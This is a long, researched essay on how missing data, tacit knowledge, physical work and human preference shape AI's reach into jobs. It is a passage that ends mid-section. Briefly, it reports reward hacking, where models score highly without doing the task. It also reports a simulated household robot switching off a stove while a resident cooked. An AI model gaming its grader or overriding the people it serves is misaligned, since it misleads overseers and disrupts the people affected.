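An AI agent can start a job as a new employee would, by reading the files and asking questions, but it can learn only what the files contain and what its colleagues will tell it. Cowen's sixth principle is to gather data, because much of it, including referee reports and laboratory records, has never gone into a model. Over the next few decades, Cowen expects jobs for people who collect data on the environment, job safety, building sites, management, public health, farming and education.

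Other economists go further and argue that a lack of data protects existing jobs. Benjamin Shiller of Brandeis University told Fortune (2026) that the more unusual a job is, the less likely AI is to take it, because AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn the same thing. Garicano similarly wrote in Silicon Continent that AI makes textbook knowledge easy to get but hardly affects local knowledge, which he thinks creates a much larger share of the value of messy jobs.

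How much a lack of data protects a job from AI depends on why the data are missing. Public training data include neither a company's emails nor a carpenter's feel for wood, but the company can give its emails to an AI agent immediately.

### Four reasons for a missing record

Often nobody records the facts a worker has to deal with. Garicano's example is a building contractor dealing with late lumber, ground too muddy for concrete, and an electrician bickering with a plumber. These facts are easy to state, but they stop mattering within days, so few people write them down.

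In 1945, Friedrich Hayek used facts like these to argue against central planning. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had proposed that a planning board with enough information could run an economy. Hayek answered that no board could gather "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" as it changed, so the person on the spot should decide. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) repeats two of his examples: knowing which vehicle is about to make a half-empty journey and which surplus stock could cover an interruption in supplies. In science, the record may be missing because nobody has run the experiment. Cowen told Sana that physicists trying to unite quantum mechanics with general relativity may lack experimental data more than intelligence.

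Most of Cowen's examples exist as records, such as a journal's referee reports or a laboratory's notebooks, but their owners keep them private or nobody has scanned them. An AI developer needs permission to train on these records, while the owner can usually use them without asking anyone.

Some knowledge never becomes text because the people who have it can't explain it. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell." In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) gives the examples of riding a bicycle and recognising an adult's face in a baby photograph. Economists call it *Polanyi's paradox* that people can do many tasks whose rules they can't state. This matters for automation because programmers can't write down rules that nobody can state.

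David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the paradox to explain who gained from computers. Software took over clerical work that followed explicit rules. Doctors, lawyers and managers, whose work depends on judgement, could get information more easily and became more valuable. A limit of conventional programming protected them, but AI learns from examples instead of rules, and Autor describes it as "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge."

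People may also keep knowledge to themselves because sharing it would weaken their position. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, surveyed 1,039 American workers. More than 80 per cent said they knew things about dealing with clients and managing projects that their firm's documents and training materials left out. The researchers showed some of the workers a video explaining that employers can train AI on records of employees' work, and showed the rest a similar video without that information. Those who saw the first video were less willing to document what they do.

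Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes a later version of the experiment, in which researchers offered 971 participants a $10 bonus for the right to use their past survey answers. Of those who had seen the explanation, 41 per cent refused, compared with 25 per cent of the others. The participants earn money by answering surveys, so this was a real decision about records of their own paid work. But survey answers are worth much less than the knowledge a person gains in a 20-year career, so the experiment is only a rough guide to what people would do at their main jobs.

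### Three routes to a skill

A model can acquire a skill by imitating examples, by practising, or by reading documents while it works.

To train a model by imitation, a developer collects many examples of finished work and adjusts the model's internal settings until it produces similar work. This is how models learned to write from text on the internet. A company can then *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on examples from a particular job, such as transcripts from its best call-centre agents, who don't have to explain what they do well.

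In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. In one of their examples, the model uses a simulated spreadsheet program to turn raw data into a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the table with a correct one. The model learns nothing if all its attempts fail or all succeed, so several interviewees wanted tasks that it already solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time.

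A model can read new documents without further training. The user supplies them with the request or lets the model search for them, and the model uses them for that task. An agent can therefore use this morning's delivery schedule, which could not have been in its training data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reported in 2025 that models could take in between a few hundred and a couple of thousand pages at once.

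The table shows which routes remain open for each kind of missing data.

| Why the data are missing | Imitating examples | Practising against a grader | Reading at the moment of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded them | Closed until someone records the work | Open if a simulation can replace the workplace | Closed, though an agent can ask people |
| The owner keeps them private | Open only to the owner | Mostly open, since a copy of the software may be enough | Open to the owner immediately |
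| Nobody can put the knowledge into words | Open with enough recorded examples | Open if a grader can check the result | Open only for the part experts can express |
| The holder withholds them | Closed unless someone else has similar examples | Open if a grader can check the result | Closed |

An experiment by the investment firm Bridgewater Associates helps to separate what experts can explain from what they can only demonstrate. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six small tasks from an investor's day, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional. Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to say how they decide. Leading AI models averaged about 50 per cent accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised the average to the mid-70s, and the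 best model reached 78.2 per cent. Bridgewater then trained an open model, Qwen3-235B, using answers that its experts had helped to correct. It reached 84.7 per cent, making about 30 per cent fewer mistakes than the best of the other models at roughly a fourteenth of the cost per task.

Most of the improvement came from the written instructions, so a lot of what looked like tacit knowledge was something nobody had yet tried to write down. Examples then conveyed some of what the instructions had missed. "Accuracy" here means agreement with Bridgewater's investors. The model learned to reproduce their judgement, including their mistakes, and the experiment did not test whether that judgement makes money.

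Bridgewater also limited how much time it needed from its experts. It first bought labels from non-experts, though many of these labels were wrong. It then trained a model on them and sent its own experts only the cases where the model and the label disagreed.

### Where a check can replace examples

In mathematics, developers can train a model without worked examples, using only problems whose answers a computer can verify. This makes practice tasks fairly easy to produce. Barber and Denain trace the current wave of such training to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems. They quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who observed that models trained on many checkable tasks spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning to people. But one supplier told them that practice on mathematics carries over less well to other abilities.

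In *Training AI models might be the chance for a workplace power play*, O'Connor points out that programmers posted vast amounts of material on public forums and that anyone can test whether code works. She contrasts programming with jobs where the knowledge is still in employees' heads.

The answers used to check a model's work have to be right, however. Bridgewater (2026) trained a small mathematics model against answers that were all wrong, and its average accuracy on five tests was 9 per cent lower than after training on correct answers. The researchers had to clean the data carefully to see the effect, because 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers were right.

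Most management work has no comparable check. Garicano describes a manager who has to merge two companies with different cultures without causing many of the staff to leave. It may take a year or more to find out whether she succeeded, and nobody can repeat the merger with a different manager to see what difference she made. If a developer asked experienced managers to write a marking scheme for another model to apply, the scheme would contain only what those managers can put into words, so Polanyi's paradox would limit the grader too.

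A researcher told Barber and Denain that even in programming, many solutions pass the tests but only some are well designed. Their interviewees worried most about *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score without doing the task. If that is a constant problem with software tests, it will probably be worse when grading how well a model manages people.

### What it costs to fill the gaps

A large industry now supplies the missing examples and graders. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe start-ups that hire lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to grade AI models' answers. One of them, Mercor, pays more than $2 million a day to over 30,000 contractors who are active each week, according to Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), in *When you go from $2 million a month*. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026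 was $614 million, 70 per cent more than a year earlier, and about 91 per cent of it came from companies that develop AI models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

Those companies also buy simulated workplaces. Barber and Denain's interviewees, speaking in early 2026, mostly said that a single practice task costs between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack may cost around $300,000. Suppliers charge four or five times as much for exclusive use. The interviewees saw office workflows, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, as a major area of growth.

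These prices allow a rough test of Shiller's claim that unusual jobs are safer. Suppose a developer could train a model for a niche occupation with 1,000 practice tasks (an invented figure). At $1,000 each, the tasks cost $1 million. A copy of the occupation's main software adds $300,000, and computing adds $2.4 million, based on an estimate of $2,400 per task cited by Barber and Denain. The total is $3.7 million. If the occupation employs 2,000 people at $60,000 a year, this is about 3 per cent of their combined annual pay. If it employs only 50 people, the total exceeds their combined annual pay. So rarity alone protects only very small occupations. Larger niches need some other protection, such as their work being hard to grade reliably.

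Employers also collect records without commissioning them. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in which about 90 per cent of American firms said they monitored their workers in some way, and 55 per cent said they monitored the content of communications. Three-quarters collected data on workers through monitoring tools, and nine in ten of those firms gave workers no way to opt out. Some office software records an employee clicking through applications and copying data between forms, then builds a bot that repeats the routine. The Harvard Business School AI Institute also points to meeting assistants such as Granola and Otter, which record precisely how a capable person handles a difficult client.

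The survey figures measure monitoring, not how many firms train AI on the results. The recordings are also incomplete, since a transcript contains what someone said to the client but not why they said it, or the conversation in the corridor afterwards.

Companies that own such records can now use them without being AI developers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation and was extending its services to ordinary businesses. A business starts with a capable open model and trains it further for its own work, much as Bridgewater did.

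### Recording your own job

The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. These start-ups illustrate the difficulty with Cowen's advice to gather data. The collector earns money now, but whoever does the recorded work becomes less protected from AI.

The difficulty applies to only some of the work on Cowen's list. Soil and diseases keep changing, so the people who measure or track them have to keep collecting new data. Data on management or building sites may also record how people do their jobs, and a developer may need a good set of those examples only once.

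The jobs created so far are also smaller than the headline numbers suggest. Mercor pays its 30,000 active contractors about $14 million a week, or roughly $470 each. It puts its experts' average pay at more than $95 an hour, which implies about five hours of work a week, so for most contractors this looks like a well-paid sideline. Together they would do the work of around 3,700 full-time employees. The weekly and hourly pay figures come from different pages and may not cover exactly the same people, and Mercor has several competitors whose contractors aren't counted here.

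The contractors' share of the revenue may also shrink. 茄子 reports that Mercor pays them about two-thirds of what it earns and had a gross margin of 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects that margin to reach 56 per cent by 2030. If contractors remain its main direct cost, they would get less than half of its revenue.

Cullen and colleagues model a firm that employs several workers over two periods. The firm trains an AI system on what the workers reveal in the first period. In the second, it can get some output from that system even if it leaves a position empty, so it can offer lower wages. Workers who foresee this hold back knowledge, which reduces output in the first period and makes the AI system worse. Under some conditions, even the firm ends up worse off than without AI.

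Most of the surveyed workers wanted the right to sell their own data, but in the model this can leave workers worse off. Suppose ten claims handlers have equally useful recordings, and a system trained on any one set is worth $1 million to their employer. If one handler refuses to sell, the employer uses a colleague's recordings and loses nothing, so it has no reason to pay her. The same is true of all ten, so the employer keeps the whole $1 million. If the ten can only sell together, their refusal would cost the employer $1 million, so they can bargain for a share.

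Cowen's advice therefore makes sense for one claims handler acting alone. Refusing would not protect her job, because a colleague's recordings could be used instead, so she may as well take a fee if anyone offers one. It is worse advice for all ten handlers as a group. Someone whose knowledge nobody else can supply is in a different position, because she can set a price for it or keep it secret.

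Workers may also find it hard to recover from the loss. In an interview quoted by Conversable Economist, Autor said he worries less about jobs running out than about expertise losing its market value. People rarely move between very different expert occupations in mid-career, because the new one requires so much education. Their children may choose another field, but that doesn't help the parents.

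### When local knowledge can travel

Hayek thought the person on the spot should decide because nobody could transfer her knowledge elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig examine what happens when AI makes this possible. In their example, a local manager in a chain of cafés learns what the neighbourhood likes, and her knowledge is useful only in combination with the shop and its ovens. If nobody can transfer her knowledge, it is best for her to control the shop as well. Otherwise head office could shut her out, and she would have less reason to learn about the neighbourhood.

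Once AI can record and transfer what she knows, head office can have both the knowledge and the shop. For a chain with two local managers, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central control is more efficient whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value she could achieve without head office. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value by more than 60 per cent to guarantee that central control is better. If she could achieve none of it alone, any gain from coordination is enough.

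The biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies did something similar in the 1980s, when it used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields described the manager's responsibility as "to execute the plan – not to plan." The shops still had managers, but the managers no longer made the decisions that had depended on local knowledge. Workers who rely on local knowledge to protect them from AI might therefore keep their jobs but lose the part that justified their pay.

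Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also give local businesses knowledge now held at head offices. In a franchise, the hard-to-explain skills in marketing and supply chains are often at head office, while many local decisions already follow a manual. With AI, the owner of an independent restaurant could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does. This is plausible, but it helps people who own a business or are willing to start one, and does less for an employee whose main advantage over head office was knowing the neighbourhood.

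### How long each gap may last

Privacy probably protects jobs for the shortest time, because the employer who might automate the work often owns the records. Security concerns and law can slow automation. Meta, for example, suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. But that incident is a reason for caution about sharing data with outsiders, which a firm can avoid by running an open model on its own computers.

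Knowledge that experts can't put into words gives people a longer-lasting advantage over AI, but how long it lasts depends on how often similar cases come up. Bridgewater's investors judge articles every day, so the firm could collect plenty of examples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that models do worse where cases are rare, and that people keep an advantage in diagnosing unusual diseases. They expect this advantage to shrink as models get better at learning from a few examples. Shiller's argument has the same weakness, since it depends on AI continuing to need much more data than a person does.

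Where nobody has recorded the work, AI will lack data on it until recording becomes cheap and acceptable. Recording video meetings is already cheap. On a building site, a person or device still has to check the mud, and yesterday's record doesn't help much today. The need for local facts that quickly go out of date may therefore protect workers on site for a long time, although cameras and robots could collect some of those facts.

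Withholding knowledge works for longer when no one else has it. It may work for the rest of an experienced negotiator's career if she has her own contacts, but it won't work at all for one of ten interchangeable claims handlers.

The lack of a reliable way to check whether work was done well may outlast all of these gaps, because more recording does not fix it. For example, a company could film every meeting a manager attends and still not know which of her decisions were good.

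### Do data-poor occupations see less automation?

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* is the nearest thing to a survey of data by occupation. It matches 29 AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, to the American government's catalogue of occupations. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 listed tasks, or about 5 per cent. The paper counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more test questions. By that measure, 208 of 923 occupations are covered, including 29 of the 36 in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries.

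This fits the idea that AI developers have paid most attention to work with plentiful data and clear answers. But benchmarks are tests, and their number is a poor measure of how much training data exists. Mercor includes only public benchmarks that models have not yet mastered, so a task can be missing because AI already does it well. Mercor also sells data and tests, so it has an interest in finding gaps.

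The map is also a poor guide to how much of a job AI could do. It covers similar shares of management occupations (21 of 56) and office and administrative occupations (21 of 51), although Garicano would expect the managers to be much safer. A few questions about budgets can be enough to count a manager's occupation as covered.

Mercor does not compare coverage with AI use, hiring or pay, and no published study appears to have tested directly whether occupations with fewer records see less automation. A simple comparison between occupations would not settle this. Programming, for example, had automatic tests and few legal barriers as well as public examples, so its early automation can't show how much the examples mattered. Better evidence would come from workplaces that do the same work but started keeping detailed records at different times, such as hospitals that began recording consultations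 in different years.

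## Physical work: sites, bodies and robots

Even if an AI system had a complete record of a building site, someone would still have to carry the lumber. Cowen told Sana that without universal humanoid robots, "most things that happen go through human bodies." His examples include rooftop solar, grid maintenance, elder care, laboratory experiments and clinical trials.

Better robots would weaken Cowen's case for roofers and grid workers much more than his case for clinical trials. A good enough robot could replace a roofer's hands and balance, but no robot can stand in for a drug trial patient, because doctors need to observe how the patient's body reacts. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) predicted that people would do most of the data gathering even with good humanoid robots. He also thinks regulators will want drugs and devices tested on people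 even if everyone trusts an AI simulation.

### What makes physical work hard to automate

A spreadsheet program works the same way in every office, but roofs differ in slope and condition. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated test of household robots, measures how much differences between sites affect performance. The researchers had Gemma, an open model from Google, control a robot in one main house and then in ten other homes, using only tasks that a scripted program could complete. Gemma succeeded at 60 per cent of matching tasks in the main house and 42 per cent in the other homes. It also broke rules that it had never broken in the main house. In seven of the eight homes where the researchers tried one task, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. A robot's record at one site is therefore a poor guide to its performance at the next, although Gemma is not among the strongest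 models and a better one might do well everywhere.

Many manual tasks also depend on touch. A person pushing a key into a lock feels it catch and adjusts the angle. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested programs that control robots using camera images and depth measurements, in simulated layouts that were new to the programs. After a round of improvement, they stacked bowls in 86 per cent of trials but inserted a key in only 18 per cent and plugged in a charger in 23 per cent. Precision does not explain all the differences, since the programs fastened screws in 82 per cent of trials but packed objects into a box in 7 per cent.

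Some mistakes in physical work, such as cutting through a live cable, can't be undone, whereas most office mistakes can. Small failure rates also add up over many steps. A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 50-step job without an error about 60 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will do so about 95 per cent of the time. Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, compared three planning methods on long household tasks in simulation. The best method completed 72 per cent of the work on average, but finished only 45 per cent of the tasks.

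Average success is also the wrong measure where a rare error can injure someone. A family might accept a robot that folds towels badly, but not one that occasionally leaves the gas on. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, argue that a household robot should stay safe in unfamiliar situations even when it can't finish the task, and that existing methods can fail to ensure this.

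Finally, a company can copy a software agent for almost nothing, while every robot needs its own motors, batteries and repairs. *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* (Blake, 2026) puts the manufacturing cost of an industrial humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000. Such a robot runs for two to four hours on a charge, while industrial shifts last eight to 12 hours.

### Moravec's paradox and the shortage of robot data

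The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this pattern, known as *Moravec's paradox*, by evolution. Animals have been evolving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us even though they are extremely complicated. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult, but takes less machinery to reproduce. If he was right, how hard people find a job is a poor guide to how soon a machine will do it, and a lawyer's work may be automated before a gardener's.

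Part of the paradox has weakened. In *Robots are questions as well as answers*, Mulgan (2026) describes robots that sprint, dance and get through obstacle courses, though he still doesn't own one and suspects his readers don't either. The robotics company Physical Intelligence argues in its announcement of *π0.5* (2025) that agility is no longer the biggest challenge, and that it is harder for a robot to do even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects.

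Language models learned to handle variety from the enormous range of text on the internet. Nobody has a comparable archive of what hands do, how hard they press and what happens next. Developers try to fill this gap in three main ways.

In *teleoperation*, a person steers the robot and a computer records every movement. The data fit the robot exactly, but each hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's time. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the data for a robotics contest with 100 simulated household activities, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. People had demonstrated each activity 200 times by teleoperation, which gave about 1,950 hours of recordings.

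First-person video is much cheaper, because people can record it while doing chores. *Project Go-Big*, from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, announced a partnership with the property company Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes. Figure reported that its robots had learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone. It has since built a dataset of human behaviour called Index. According to the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, equivalent to about 2,100 people recording at once. But video doesn't show how hard a hand is pressing, and a robot's hand differs from a person's.

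A robot can practise much faster in simulation than in the real world, without breaking anything. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company trained the lowest layer of its control software entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. Developers vary the simulated conditions so that the software will also cope with real ones. Household tasks are harder to learn this way. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), a model trained on simulated kitchens dropped bowls just before they reached the microwave and tried to turn on the wrong burner. It rarely managed to flip food from a pan onto a plate, a movement that few of its other tasks resembled.

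### Homes, factories and warehouses in 2026

In September 2026 Figure tested its latest model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes around San Francisco that its robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) by the technology outlet 爱范儿. A version that had not first learned from Index succeeded 9 per cent of the time.

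The test was strict. 腾讯科技 explains that tidying counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and that a single safety intervention by a person made a trial a failure. But Figure ran the test itself, and had trained the robots on these three chores elsewhere. The results show that a robot can do a chore it already knows in a new home, which is the difficulty Physical Intelligence described, but not that it can learn a new chore there. The robot is also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) timed the folding of four towels at more than five minutes.

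Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the company 1X is taking orders for its NEO home robot at $20,000, or $499 a month, and plans its first American deliveries for 2026. NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote human expert to supervise harder tasks, so some of the work will still need a person.

Factories remove variety by bringing identical parts to the same spot, so a machine can repeat one movement for years. Almost none of the five million industrial robots at work in 2025 needed to be universal or humanoid. Salvador cites that count from the International Federation of Robotics, and it is 9 per cent higher than a year earlier.

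Humanoid robots are now entering the same factories. In a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure robot placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one part every 50 seconds. A full-time employee would have worked about 1,700 hours over those ten months. BMW had to adapt the plant to the robot by adding safety barriers and improving 5G coverage.

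Sales of humanoid robots are growing quickly from a low base. The industry news site HumanoidMegaHub cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth, and some of those robots may be there more to attract visitors than to replace staff. The site also reports that Amazon is running a new AI model on 500 robots.

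Cowen's premise about universal humanoids is therefore true, but it is a weaker reason to think physical jobs are safe than it seems. An employer doesn't need a robot that can do everything if it can buy a machine for one task or rearrange the workplace to suit such a machine. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, recalls that his Financial Times colleague Martin Wolf had decided gardening was probably the safest job in the world. The next morning the newspaper described automated irrigation, laser scarecrows and a solar-powered weeding robot. Harford doesn't expect the gardener's job to disappear, but each of these machines could take over part of it. The same reasoning suggests that solar installation will be easier to automate on large solar farms, with thousands of identical frames on level ground, than on old roofs.

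### Laboratories and clinical trials

Cowen grants in his column that laboratories will automate particular functions, but thinks robots are "very far from taking over our labs." Repeated laboratory procedures are like factory work, and machines have long been able to pipette liquids and screen large numbers of compounds because the samples come in standard plates and tubes. In the *PyRUA-REAL* tests, inserting tubes was the most reliable precision task, succeeding 89 per cent of the time. People still have to set up an unfamiliar procedure, handle animals, clear a blocked machine and notice that a sample looks wrong.

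Automation can run more experiments at once, but it can't speed up some of them. A drug trial with a two-year follow-up still has to wait two years to see whether patients recover or relapse. This supports Cowen's view that AI will produce ideas faster than anyone can test them.

It is less clear how many people the testing will employ, since machines may take over much of the hands-on work in each experiment. Cowen expects millions of people to do this work, but he acknowledged at DeepMind that few people formally run experiments today and that he knows of no job classification for them, which makes his forecast hard to check.

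He also expects more people to take part in experiments as subjects. Machines can't replace these subjects, but few people could make a career of being one, since a trial needs patients with a particular disease or volunteers who haven't recently taken another drug. The staff who recruit patients, give the treatment and take samples have ordinary jobs, which software and machines can partly automate.

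### Driving as a test case

Driving should be easier to automate than housework, because a car needs no hands and roads have lanes, signs and rules. Yet Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix until 2020.

Cowen told Russ Roberts on EconTalk that he expects Tesla to offer a cheaper alternative to Waymo within ten years. But he doubts that driverless taxis will replace all human drivers soon. Waymo's passengers don't yet pay the full cost of their rides, he said, and taxi drivers don't earn much, so replacing them saves less than one might think. He also suspects that each extra ride will cost more than people expect once the service is universal and has to handle every possible problem.

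Marginal Revolution (2026), Cowen's blog, reports that people now get paid to close the doors of Waymo cars. Driverless cars created this job, but closing a door takes far less time than driving. Suppose a city has 100 taxis that each run for 16 hours a day, which requires 1,600 hours of driving. If driverless taxis each need an hour of human work a day for cleaning, charging, closing doors and remote help, the fleet needs only 100 hours. People would have to take 16 times as many taxi rides for the fleet to provide as much work as before.

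Cowen mentions loading and personal contact as protections for truck drivers. A manufacturer's caution can also keep a person in the cab, even when the software can drive. In spring 2025, Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

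That protection may not last. A ten-hour haul might include an hour of loading and local driving at each end. If software drives the eight hours in between, ten hauls need 20 hours of human work instead of 100. The tasks Cowen mentions would survive, and the workers doing them could sleep at home, but far fewer workers would be needed unless freight grew fivefold.

Employment figures may be slow to reflect such changes because many taxi drivers work for themselves and would still count as employed if competition from driverless cars left them with fewer fares and lower earnings. A better test would compare drivers' hourly earnings in cities that got robotaxis early with those in cities that got them late. Cowen is optimistic even if the occupation disappears completely. "I think that will be fine," he told Roberts, since he expects other jobs to replace it.

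### What a robot costs per hour

Renting a NEO for $499 a month costs about $5.50 an hour if it works three hours a day, and about $2.10 if it works eight. Both rates are below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, so the rent alone no longer makes a household robot more expensive than a person.

Including speed and failure changes the comparison. The necessary figures aren't all available for any single robot, so the table combines NEO's price with the results of Figure's robots. The table assumes that a person folds four towels in about a minute, which makes the robot a fifth as fast, and that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. The last column gives the cost of successfully completing as much work as a person does in an hour.

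| Assumptions | Cost per hour of running | Cost of one human hour's work |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours a day, a fifth of human speed, 56% success, no supervision | $5.50 | $50 |
| The same, but eight hours a day | $2.10 | $19 |
| Eight hours a day, with one supervisor paid $20 an hour for every ten robots | $4.10 | $36 |
| The same, but half of human speed and 95% success | $4.10 | $9 |

Someone who pays a cleaner $20 an hour would therefore gain little or nothing from the robot today, but would save more than half if it became two and a half times as fast and rarely failed. Neither improvement requires cheaper hardware. The table leaves out repairs, electricity and breakages, and a failed attempt can do far more harm than wasting time if the robot drops something valuable or hurts someone.

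Industrial humanoids require a larger investment. At the BMW pilot's rate of use, a robot works about 1,500 hours a year. If it lasts three years, Blake's range of manufacturing costs works out to $7 to $33 an hour, before maintenance, supervision and the maker's profit. Running it for two shifts a day would sharply reduce the hourly cost, but a robot that has to recharge every few hours needs spare batteries or a second robot to take over.

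### The case for capable robots within years

Cowen expects most of the economy to need people for 20 or 30 years, but robots could become capable well before then if they no longer depend on slow progress within robotics. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a November 2026 survey, reports that within weeks of OpenAI releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, general-purpose models matched or beat software trained specifically for robot tasks on many benchmarks. In one early evaluation, Astra did this without any training on the tasks. If a general model can determine what a robot should do, each new model could improve every robot that uses it, and robotics would advance as fast as the rest of AI.

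Figure also found that success in new homes rose predictably as it added human data, and it has committed $3.5 billion of computing to training Helix, according to 腾讯科技. The programs in *PyRUA-REAL* never managed to stack the bowls until a round of improvement raised their success rate to 86 per cent. AI systems that do more of the research could make such rounds faster and cheaper, and mass production should lower the price of the robots.

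But a model can lead a benchmark and still fail most of the time. In *CAPEX* (2026), which used simulated kitchens, Astra placed a mug under a coffee machine in 3 of 20 attempts, moved an object from a counter to a cabinet in 2, and moved one from a drawer to a counter in none. When the researchers used a method that adapts the model's reasoning to experience, the successes rose to 6, 12 and 13. This is rapid progress, but still far from the reliability a paying customer would expect, and it has been shown only in simulation. Each success costs between $1.43 and $5.80 and can serve as a demonstration for training a cheaper model.

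*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* sets out four levels of work: a single action, a whole task, a workflow, and a standing role, such as being responsible for breakfast every day. Only the last resembles a job, and the survey treats it as a goal for future research. It also points out that robots, unlike software agents, have to react in time and can't undo some of their actions.

Manufacturing is another limit. The Russian science writer Губайловский, in *Будет ли на Земле 1 миллиард роботов-гуманоидов к 2050 году*, contrasts roboticists' doubts with Morgan Stanley's forecast of nearly a billion humanoid robots by 2050. If companies ship about 55,000 this year, output would have to grow by roughly 43 per cent a year to reach that total, even if no robots wore out. Output in 2050 would then be almost 300 million robots, about three times the number of motor vehicles the world now makes in a year.

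But robots could affect many workers long before that. If output doubled every year, companies would make about 900,000 humanoids in 2030, more than all the industrial robots that factories now install in a year. That would be enough to change warehouse work in some countries, but not to replace most of the world's builders, cleaners and carers.

In *the messy middle*, Kinder expects it to be years, possibly decades, before AI and robots can do essentially all human labour, and says nobody knows how many. The history of driverless cars supports her caution. If household robots took as long to get from Figure's test to a dependable public service as Waymo took from its start, they would arrive in 2037. AI-assisted research could shorten that, but homes are harder than roads, which could lengthen it. An arrival in 2037 would still be well within the career of an apprentice who starts today,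 and sooner than Cowen's 20 to 30 years.

Physical workers may also lose pay before robots can do their work. Harford describes the Jennifer unit, a headset that tells warehouse pickers where to go and what to take from the shelf. Pickers still do the physical work but hardly have to think. An AI system with a camera could similarly talk an inexperienced person through much of a solar installation or a laboratory procedure, which would make it harder for experienced installers and technicians to charge for what they know.

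## Work that customers, courts and regulators want a person to do

Even if a machine could do a nurse's whole job equally well, some patients would still want a human nurse, the law might still require one, and the hospital might take decades to reorganise. Better models and robots don't directly remove these protections, which depend on what people want and allow, though people's wishes and laws can change too.

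Most of the jobs on Cowen's list of human work are ones that people want a person to do. He told Sana's Joel Hellermark, who was interviewing him, that Claude or GPT would have given quite good answers, but that Hellermark wanted a person "for whatever reasons." He applies the same idea to teaching, where he thinks people will supply motivation more than information. If so, a teacher who mainly explains things would be less protected from AI than one who gets students to work. In his clearest example, from politics, he expects people to keep writing the laws for AI even though he thinks AI would write them better.

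Cowen has followed this reasoning in moving from writing to talks, podcasts and mentoring. He thinks some people will still want to read him specifically, but that he can't compete with AI on quality for much longer. He now makes two or three times as many podcasts as before, because people don't want to hear an AI podcast, whereas with writing "they don't know." He expects readers to accept AI writing in time, although they rebel against it now. If he is right, the preference for human writers is temporary, and he doesn't explain why the preference for human podcasters should last longer. Listeners may feel they know the host, but that helps someone with Cowen's following much more than a beginner.

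### How cheaper goods could create work for people

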